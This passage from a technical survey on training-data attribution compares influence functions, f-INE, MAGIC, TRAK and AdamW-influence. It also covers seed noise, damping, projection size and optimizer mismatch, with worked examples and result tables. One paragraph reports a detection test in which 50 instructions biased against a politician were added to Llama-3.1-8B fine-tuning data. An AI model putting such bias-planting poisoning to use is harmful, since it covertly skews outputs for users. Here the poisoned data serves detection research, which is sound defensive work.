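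Panda and colleagues measure the difference by how easily someone could tell P from Q. Imagine a statistician who sees the loss from one run and has to guess whether the example was in the training data. She can wrongly conclude that it was missing, with probability α, or wrongly conclude that it was present, with probability β. Lowering one error raises the other, and the curve of the smallest possible β for each α describes the example's influence. If the curve matches the one for two normal distributions with a standard deviation of 1 and means that differ by μ, then

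$$\mu = \Phi^{-1}(1 - \alpha) - \Phi^{-1}(\beta),$$

where Φ is the standard normal distribution function. The score is μ, and a positive value means that the loss tends to be higher without the example. If deletion raises the mean loss from 1.6 to 1.9 and the standard deviation stays at 0.3, μ is 1. With α at 5%, the statistician would still fail to notice the deletion 74% of the time. For the earlier effect of 0.01, μ is 0.033, and she would fail to notice it almost 95% of the time, hardly better than guessing.

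The curves for d₁ and d₂ cross, so they give no single ranking. Panda and colleagues argue that this problem disappears in practice because training combines many similar steps, which makes the curve approach the normal one, just as sums of many random numbers approach a normal distribution. Every example would then have a single score μ. But their result describes what a statistician could learn from the results of every step. It sets an upper limit on what one could learn from the final loss and doesn't show that the final losses are normally distributed, so an example like d₂ could still exist.

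Measuring μ directly would take hundreds of runs, so the f-INE algorithm estimates it from one run plus a second model that helps to remove trends. After each pass through the data, it compares the query's gradient with the gradients of two batches, a random one that contains the example and another that doesn't. It then looks for the threshold that best separates the two sets of comparisons. However, both models train on the example throughout, so f-INE has no data from training without it. It measures variation between batches and stages of training, which could differ a lot from the variation between seeds.

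*Which Rollout Taught It That?* (2026) reports different results from three training runs with identical settings. In each run, a language model learned from its own attempts at a task, called rollouts. After controlling for the text's fluency, the size of a rollout's gradient separated two groups of rollouts better than chance in the first run, its direction did so in the second, and both did in the third. Confidence intervals computed within each run were too narrow to reflect these differences.

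f-INE did well in Panda and colleagues' own tests. They added 50 instructions biased against Joe Biden to the fine-tuning data of Llama-3.1-8B, a language model with eight billion parameters, and looked for them among the highest-scoring 20% of the data. f-INE found more than 60% of them, compared with 44% for LESS, a version of TracIn for language models.

f-INE's scores also varied less across three seeds than those from LESS. The standard deviation of an example's score, divided by the absolute value of its mean, was on average 64% lower. Part of this difference may come from how f-INE calculates scores. It picks the threshold that gives the largest score, which pushes scores away from zero and makes the same standard deviation smaller relative to the mean.

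### Explaining one particular run

Ilyas and Engstrom avoid noise between seeds by asking about a single run. Let f(D′) be the output after training on a changed dataset D′, and let f̂(D′) be a method's prediction. The average squared error over seeds is

$$\mathbb{E}\big[(\hat f - f)^2\big] = \big(\hat f - \mathbb{E}[f]\big)^2 + \text{Var}(f) .$$

A better method can reduce the first term, but no method that predicts from the data alone can reduce the second. If we fix the initial weights, the order of the data and every other random choice, the same data always give the same model, so the second term is zero. We are then asking how this model would have turned out if only the data had been different.

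Averaging the effects from single runs answers the question about the training procedure, but the average doesn't determine the effect in any one run. If deleting an X-ray would have raised the loss on a wrist by 0.5 in one run and lowered it by 0.3 in another, the average effect is +0.1. Someone who knows only the average can't even tell that the two effects had opposite signs.

MAGIC had a much higher LDS than existing methods, partly because it predicts effects for one fixed seed. TRAK averages over several models and aims to predict the average effect, so it can't capture the part of an effect that is specific to one seed. Even a method that predicted the average effect perfectly could get a low score on a test that retrains with one fixed seed.

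What counts as keeping everything else the same also depends on a convention. Ilyas and Engstrom give a deleted example zero weight and leave the rest of its batch unchanged. Someone could instead remove the example and move all the later ones forward by one place, which would change many batches and might produce a quite different model. Both are reasonable ways to train without the example, but they may give different values for its effect.

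### Matching the response to the question

When a patient asks why the deployed classifier missed his fracture, he is asking about one model, so scores computed with the seed fixed answer him best. Scores averaged over many runs could lead the hospital to blame a training X-ray that usually causes such errors but did no harm in this run. To compute the fixed-seed scores, the hospital needs a full record of the run, including the initial weights and the order of the data, and training has to be smooth enough for MAGIC to work.

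An engineer fixing the problem may need a different score. If she deletes the X-ray that caused the error and retrains with a new seed, the X-ray's average effect across runs better predicts the result. Deleting it might not help at all if its effect depended on the old seed.

A hospital deciding which data to buy or remove should also average over runs, which is practical for large batches of data. Suppose accuracy varies between seeds with a standard deviation of 0.7 points, and adding 10,000 new X-rays raises it by 1 point. Eight runs with the new X-rays and eight without would estimate the gain with a standard error of 0.35 points. The whole distribution of results across runs matters more if the hospital plans to train many models and keep the best, or wants successive versions of the classifier to agree about the same patient.

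Paying for each X-ray separately is much harder to justify, because the payments would mostly depend on the random seed unless the scores were averaged over a great many runs or came from a more stable measure such as the Banzhaf value.

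## How scores depend on hyperparameters

Training settings, such as the number of layers, the optimizer and the learning rate, determine which model training produces, so changing them changes both the true effects of the training examples and the estimates of those effects. The settings of an attribution method, such as damping or projection size, change only the estimates.

Weight decay and damping are easy to confuse because both add a constant to the curvature. Weight decay is a penalty λ‖θ‖² on large weights during training, which adds 2λ to the curvature in every direction. The same penalty applies when the model is retrained without an example, so weight decay limits both the true effect of removing the example and the estimate of that effect, while damping limits only the estimate.

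### Depth, width and weight decay

In *Influence Functions in Deep Learning Are Fragile*, Basu, Pope and Feizi (2020) gave early evidence that training settings matter. They trained small networks on Iris, a dataset of 150 flowers with four measurements each, so that they could compute the Hessian exactly. They then compared influence scores for the worst-predicted test flower with the results of retraining from the trained weights.

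For a network with one hidden layer, the rank correlation was 0.97 with weight decay and 0.51 without it. Widening the hidden layer from 8 to 50 units lowered the correlation from 0.82 to 0.56. The correlation was also considerably lower in networks with eight layers, which Basu and colleagues attributed partly to the curvature, which grew with depth.

*Revisiting the Fragility of Influence Functions* (Epifano, Ramachandran and colleagues, 2023) repeated the Iris experiment 50 times and did not replicate the findings on depth and width. Neither had a statistically significant effect, although the largest curvature grew with both. However, the experiment retrained and scored only the last layer, which is a convex problem however many layers lie below it. It may therefore have been too easy to reveal a problem in the earlier layers. On MNIST and CIFAR-10, the correlation was significant only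 for a small fully connected network on MNIST and fell sharply in larger models, even though all of them used weight decay or a similar penalty.

Epifano and colleagues suspect that the test is partly responsible for the low correlations. When they retrained the MNIST network from its trained weights, the test loss jumped, which suggests that the weights had left the minimum that the influence function describes. Bae and colleagues had already found that much of the mismatch comes from comparing two different quantities. Low correlations in deep networks therefore don't show how much of the disagreement comes from errors in the scores.

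### When the formula describes the wrong optimizer

Methods that follow an example through training don't require a minimum, but their formulas have to match how the model was trained. Deng, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *How Faithful Is Trajectory-Based Data Attribution?*, tested them against a narrow version of the leave-one-out effect. They left an example out of one update, replayed the rest of the recorded run, and measured the change in loss on a validation example. They sort the errors into three levels:

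- Configuration errors occur when the formula doesn't match the training procedure.
- Algorithm errors come from approximations such as extrapolating along a straight line.
- System errors come from rounding and from randomness in graphics processors. They also affect actual retraining, and were small in these experiments.

The main configuration error is using a formula that assumes the wrong optimizer. Most formulas describe stochastic gradient descent (SGD), which moves each weight by the learning rate η times its gradient. But most modern models train with AdamW, which keeps a running average m of each weight's gradient and a running average v of the gradient's square. Apart from weight decay and small corrections, AdamW moves each weight by ηm/√v.

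Dividing by √v can reverse a ranking. Suppose √v is 1 for one weight and 0.01 for another, and the query's gradient is (1, 1). One training X-ray has the gradient (1, 0) and another has (0, 0.1). The SGD formula gives the first X-ray ten times as much credit as the second. Dividing by √v turns the second X-ray's 0.1 into 10, so that X-ray gets ten times as much credit as the first.

The full calculation is harder because leaving out an example also changes m and v, which carry the change into later steps. Deng and colleagues therefore propose AdamW-influence, which tracks changes in m and v as well as in the weights. Its main calculation needs about three times as much memory and computation as the SGD version. The table shows rank correlations between estimated and actual effects for models trained with AdamW.

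| Model and data | Learning rate | SGD formula | AdamW formula |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully connected network, MNIST | 10⁻³ | 0.075 | 0.205 |
| | 10⁻⁵ | 0.715 | 0.786 |
| Convolutional network, MNIST | 10⁻³ | 0.015 | 0.090 |
| | 10⁻⁵ | 0.526 | 0.791 |
| GPT-2, WikiText-2 | 10⁻⁴ | 0.372 | 0.734 |
| | 10⁻⁵ | 0.480 | 0.842 |
| Llama 3.2-1B, Alpaca instructions | 6 × 10⁻⁶ | 0.156 | 0.276 |
| | 5 × 10⁻⁷ | 0.330 | 0.665 |

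The convolutional network had the largest relative gain, a sixfold increase, but its correlation was still only 0.09. The gains come from matching the formula to the optimizer. When the researchers trained the fully connected network with SGD at a learning rate of 10⁻³, the SGD formula reached a correlation of 0.707 and the AdamW formula only 0.047.

### Learning rate and length of training

Once the optimizer matches, nearly all the remaining error comes from the linear approximation. Each training step adds some error, with more at higher learning rates, and these errors accumulate until the end of the run. On MNIST, the ranking within a batch was almost perfect at every learning rate tested for examples left out of one of the last few updates.

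The two factors also interact. Doubling the amount of text for GPT-2 raised the number of steps from 48 to 96. At a learning rate of 10⁻⁴, this lowered the correlation from 0.672 to 0.327, but at 10⁻⁵ the correlation fell only from 0.810 to 0.785.

The high correlations at low learning rates are less impressive than they look. The MNIST networks trained for only 78 steps, and AdamW usually moves a weight by no more than about the learning rate per step. At 10⁻⁵, few weights could have moved by much more than 0.0008, so the networks had probably learned very little. Lowering the learning rate to get better scores would also produce a different model from the one the engineer wanted to explain.

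Deng and colleagues derive a way to tell which examples have the least reliable estimates, without retraining. If u is the estimated change in the weights at step t, and H is the Hessian, the error added to weight i is roughly proportional to

$$\eta_t \left( \frac{\lVert u \rVert^2}{\sqrt{v_i}} + \frac{(Hu)_i^2}{v_i} \right).$$

Both terms are quadratic in u, so an example that moves the model twice as far has about four times the error. In four tests on MNIST, this measure had a rank correlation of 0.83 to 0.89 with the actual error in the weights. It can flag doubtful scores but not correct them, because it gives the size of the error and not its direction.

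### How damping changes a ranking

Damping affects some directions in the space of weights much more than others. Let μᵢ be the curvature in direction i, and let qᵢ and gᵢ be the components of the query's and the training example's gradients in that direction. Apart from the factor 1/n, the damped influence score is

$$\sum_i \frac{q_i\, g_i}{\mu_i + \lambda}.$$

Suppose there are two directions, a steep one with curvature 1 and a flat one with curvature 0.01. The query's gradient is (1, 0.1), training X-ray A's is (2, 0), and training X-ray B's is (0, 0.5). A's score is then 2/(1 + λ) and B's is 0.05/(0.01 + λ).

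| Damping λ | Score of A | Score of B | Ranked first |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.00 | 5.00 | B |
| 0.001 | 2.00 | 4.55 | B |
| 0.01 | 1.98 | 2.50 | B |
| 0.1 | 1.82 | 0.45 | A |
| 1 | 1.00 | 0.05 | A |

A damping of 0.1 reduces A's score by 9% and B's by 91%. A overtakes B at a damping of about 0.015. With very large damping, the curvature no longer matters, and the ranking is the same as TracIn's with a single checkpoint.

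Damping does more than make the matrix invertible, because real training also moves slowly in flat directions. If the curvature is constant, an example's effect after T steps of gradient descent depends on

$$\frac{1 - (1 - \eta \mu_i)^T}{\mu_i}$$

instead of 1/μᵢ. In very flat directions this is about ηT, which is what we would get from a damping of 1/(ηT). With a learning rate of 0.1, B's score would be 0.91 after 200 steps and 3.16 after 1,000, while A's would be 2 in both cases. A is therefore more influential in the short run and B in the long one. Dampings of 0.05 and 0.01 give the right order in each case, but no damping puts B first in both. The best damping therefore depends partly on how the model was trained. Real networks have changing curvature and more complicated optimizers, so 1/(ηT) is at best a rough guide.

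### Damping, projection size and checkpoints in practice

Wang, Deng and colleagues (2025) ran the largest study of these settings, *Taming Hyperparameter Sensitivity in Data Attribution*. They tested influence functions, TracIn, TRAK and LoGra on MNIST with a fully connected network, CIFAR-2 (a two-class version of CIFAR-10) with a ResNet-9, and WikiText-2 with GPT-2. They varied one or two settings at a time and kept the others at the original papers' defaults. For each setting they computed the linear datamodeling score (LDS) from 50 retrained models.

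Most methods were sensitive to at least one setting. Raising the damping from 10⁻⁴ to 10⁻² tripled the LDS for influence functions computed by conjugate gradients, an iterative way to multiply by the inverse Hessian. The default damping was 10⁻² for this version, 10⁻³ for LiSSA and LoGra, 10⁻⁵ for explicit inversion and zero for TRAK. A fixed value is hard to reuse on another model, because even multiplying the loss by ten multiplies the curvature by ten. *LoRIF* cites a rule that adjusts for this by setting each layer's damping to a tenth of the mean eigenvalue (the average curvature over all directions). This gives about 0.05 in the two-direction example.

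Damping also explains why TRAK's LDS can fall when the projection keeps more dimensions, as Park and colleagues had found, even though a larger projection should lose less information. Wang and colleagues found that TRAK did badly with 8,192 dimensions when damping was low, but that larger projections did better once they had tuned the damping.

Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *A Unified Theory of Random Projection for Influence Functions*, explain why the two settings interact. The usual argument for random projection is that it roughly preserves distances between gradients, but influence scores also require inverting the projected curvature matrix. Without damping, accurate scores for all gradients require at least as many dimensions as the rank of the original matrix, which is often close to the number of training examples. With damping, the number needed grows with the effective dimension,

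$$d_\lambda = \sum_i \frac{\mu_i}{\mu_i + \lambda},$$

which counts steep directions almost fully and flat ones hardly at all. In the two-direction example, it is 2 without damping and 1 with a damping of 0.1.

Suppose we project each gradient to a single number by adding its two components, which gives a projected curvature of 1.01. Without damping, A scores 2.18 and B scores 0.54, although B's true score is 5. With a damping of 0.1, the projected scores are 1.98 and 0.50, close to the damped scores without projection, 1.82 and 0.45. If the projection subtracts the second component instead, B's damped score becomes −0.41, so projecting to one dimension is unreliable even with damping.

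The small projection suppressed the effect of the flat direction, much as damping would have. This may be why larger projections need more damping, since they retain flat directions that an undamped inverse magnifies. Hu and colleagues' theory covers how well projection preserves the damped score, but not whether that score predicts the effect of retraining.

The choice of checkpoint mattered too. On MNIST, scores from a network trained for 5 epochs had the highest LDS, but the same choice did poorly for the ResNet-9 on CIFAR-2. Later checkpoints could do worse, which is surprising because the LDS compares the scores with fully trained models. This is possibly because a network's loss gradients shrink as it fits its training data, leaving less information for ranking examples, but Wang and colleagues leave the question open.

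### Why tuning is hard

An engineer can tune a classifier's learning rate by training one model for each candidate value and comparing their validation accuracies. To tune damping by LDS, she first has to retrain the model on dozens of subsets of the data. She can reuse these models for every damping value and projection size, but she has to retrain them all if she changes the optimizer or the number of layers. An engineer with enough compute to do this for a large language model might not need a fast attribution method.

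Benchmarks with known answers are easier to use, but the best setting may not transfer to other data. In *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution*, the best number of top token scores to average was higher for the invented sorting rules than for the invented functions. On FTRACE-TREX, averaging only the top ten changed the drop in accuracy by at most six percentage points in either direction. With real training data, there are no known answers to use for choosing the number.

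### Choosing damping without retraining

Wang and colleagues proposed a way to choose damping that needs only the trained model. In their experiments, the LDS usually rose to a single peak and then fell as damping increased, so they looked for an indicator that it was still rising. Because the LDS depends on ranks, which change in jumps, they replaced the rank correlation with an ordinary correlation over all subsets of a given size.

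They then proved that this correlation is still rising if one quantity exceeds another. The first quantity requires retrained models, but the second does not:

$$\xi = \frac{t_2}{\sqrt{t_1\, t_3}}, \qquad t_k = \sum_i \frac{\mu_i\, q_i^2}{(\mu_i + \lambda)^k}.$$

Here qᵢ is a component of the gradient of the query's log-odds. They average ξ over a set of test queries at each candidate damping and pick the damping whose average is closest to 0.5.

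The damped formula multiplies direction i by sᵢ = 1/(μᵢ + λ). ξ is the mean of these multipliers divided by their root mean square, with each direction weighted by μᵢqᵢ²sᵢ. It is close to 1 when damping is so large that every direction gets nearly the same multiplier, and much lower when a few flat directions get far larger multipliers than the rest. If the query gradient in the two-direction example is the gradient of the log-odds, ξ is 0.20 without damping, 0.50 at a damping of 0.02 and 0.96 at 0.1. The rule therefore gives a damping of 0.02, at which A scores slightly higher than B (1.96 versus 1.67).

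The researchers tested the rule in six settings: logistic regression and a fully connected network on MNIST, each with two choices of projection; a ResNet-9 on CIFAR-2; and a model that generates piano music. For both TRAK and a version of influence functions, the chosen damping generally gave a much higher LDS than no damping and was often close to the best. They also tried setting the damping to a fixed percentile of the eigenvalues, but no percentile worked well in every setting.

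These results make the rule a sensible default, but the theory doesn't fully justify it. The proof gives a sufficient condition for the correlation to rise, and the rule omits the half of that condition that requires retraining. The threshold of 0.5 comes from experience, apparently with the same six settings used to test it.

Thresholds of 0.4 and 0.6 gave about as good an LDS, but the ranking of individual training examples can still change with the threshold. In the two-direction example, a threshold of 0.4 gives a damping of about 0.014, and B then ranks first, with a score of 2.08 against 1.97. A hospital that wants to know which training X-ray contributed most to an error could therefore get a different answer from a threshold with a similar LDS.

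### Whether the same settings suit a dataset-level score

There is little direct evidence that settings tuned for single predictions also work for accuracy on a whole dataset. Wang and colleagues measured only the LDS for single queries. They left out Data Shapley and related methods because these need too much computation, so their study provides little evidence about the methods people use most for global importance.

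Damping can affect local and global rankings differently. With the same damping for every query, the global score is still the average of the local ones, but averaging the query gradients can remove the directions that damping affects most. Suppose a second query has the gradient (1, −0.1). The average gradient is then (1, 0), so B's global score is zero and A ranks first at any damping, even though B has the larger effect on each query alone when damping is low. If the second query's gradient is (−1, 0.1) instead, the average is (0, 0.1), and B ranks first globally at any damping.

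The rule for choosing damping wouldn't help in either case. If the average gradient lies in only one direction, ξ is 1 at every damping, so no setting brings ξ closer to 0.5 than any other.

Deng and colleagues provide some indirect evidence from experiments on selecting training data. They scored each candidate by its effect on a validation set and kept the best ones in each batch. Matching the scoring formula to the optimizer helped here as well. When Llama 3.2-1B trained on half of the candidate instructions, its perplexity on a question-answering test was 1.89 with the AdamW formula and 2.03 with the SGD formula. Using the AdamW formula to score the candidates over a complete earlier run, and then retraining, gave 1.96.

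Deng and colleagues scored each candidate example by its effect on validation loss K steps later, and tried K = 2, 5, 10 and 25 on MNIST. Estimates are most accurate when K is small, but K = 2 never gave the best selection. The best K was 5 at a learning rate of 10⁻², 10 at 10⁻³ and 25 at 10⁻⁴, though at the lowest rate it could be higher still, since 25 was the largest value they tried. A small K misses an example's later effects, while a large K accumulates error, which builds up more slowly at a low learning rate. They therefore recommend tuning K together with the learning rate. They also expect scoring over a complete run to remain competitive when the learning rate is low or training is short.

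Anyone who already has retrained models for the LDS could easily and directly test whether the same damping works best for single queries and for a whole dataset. They could compute the dataset-level version of the LDS at each damping value and compare the best value with the one for single queries. With only 50 models, a correlation near zero has a standard error of about 0.14, so small differences between settings would be hard to detect.

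An engineer who only wants to select data can instead train one model per hyperparameter setting, using the data chosen under that setting, and compare the models on a validation set. This takes far fewer training runs than the LDS, but it can favour a setting whose scores explain single predictions poorly.
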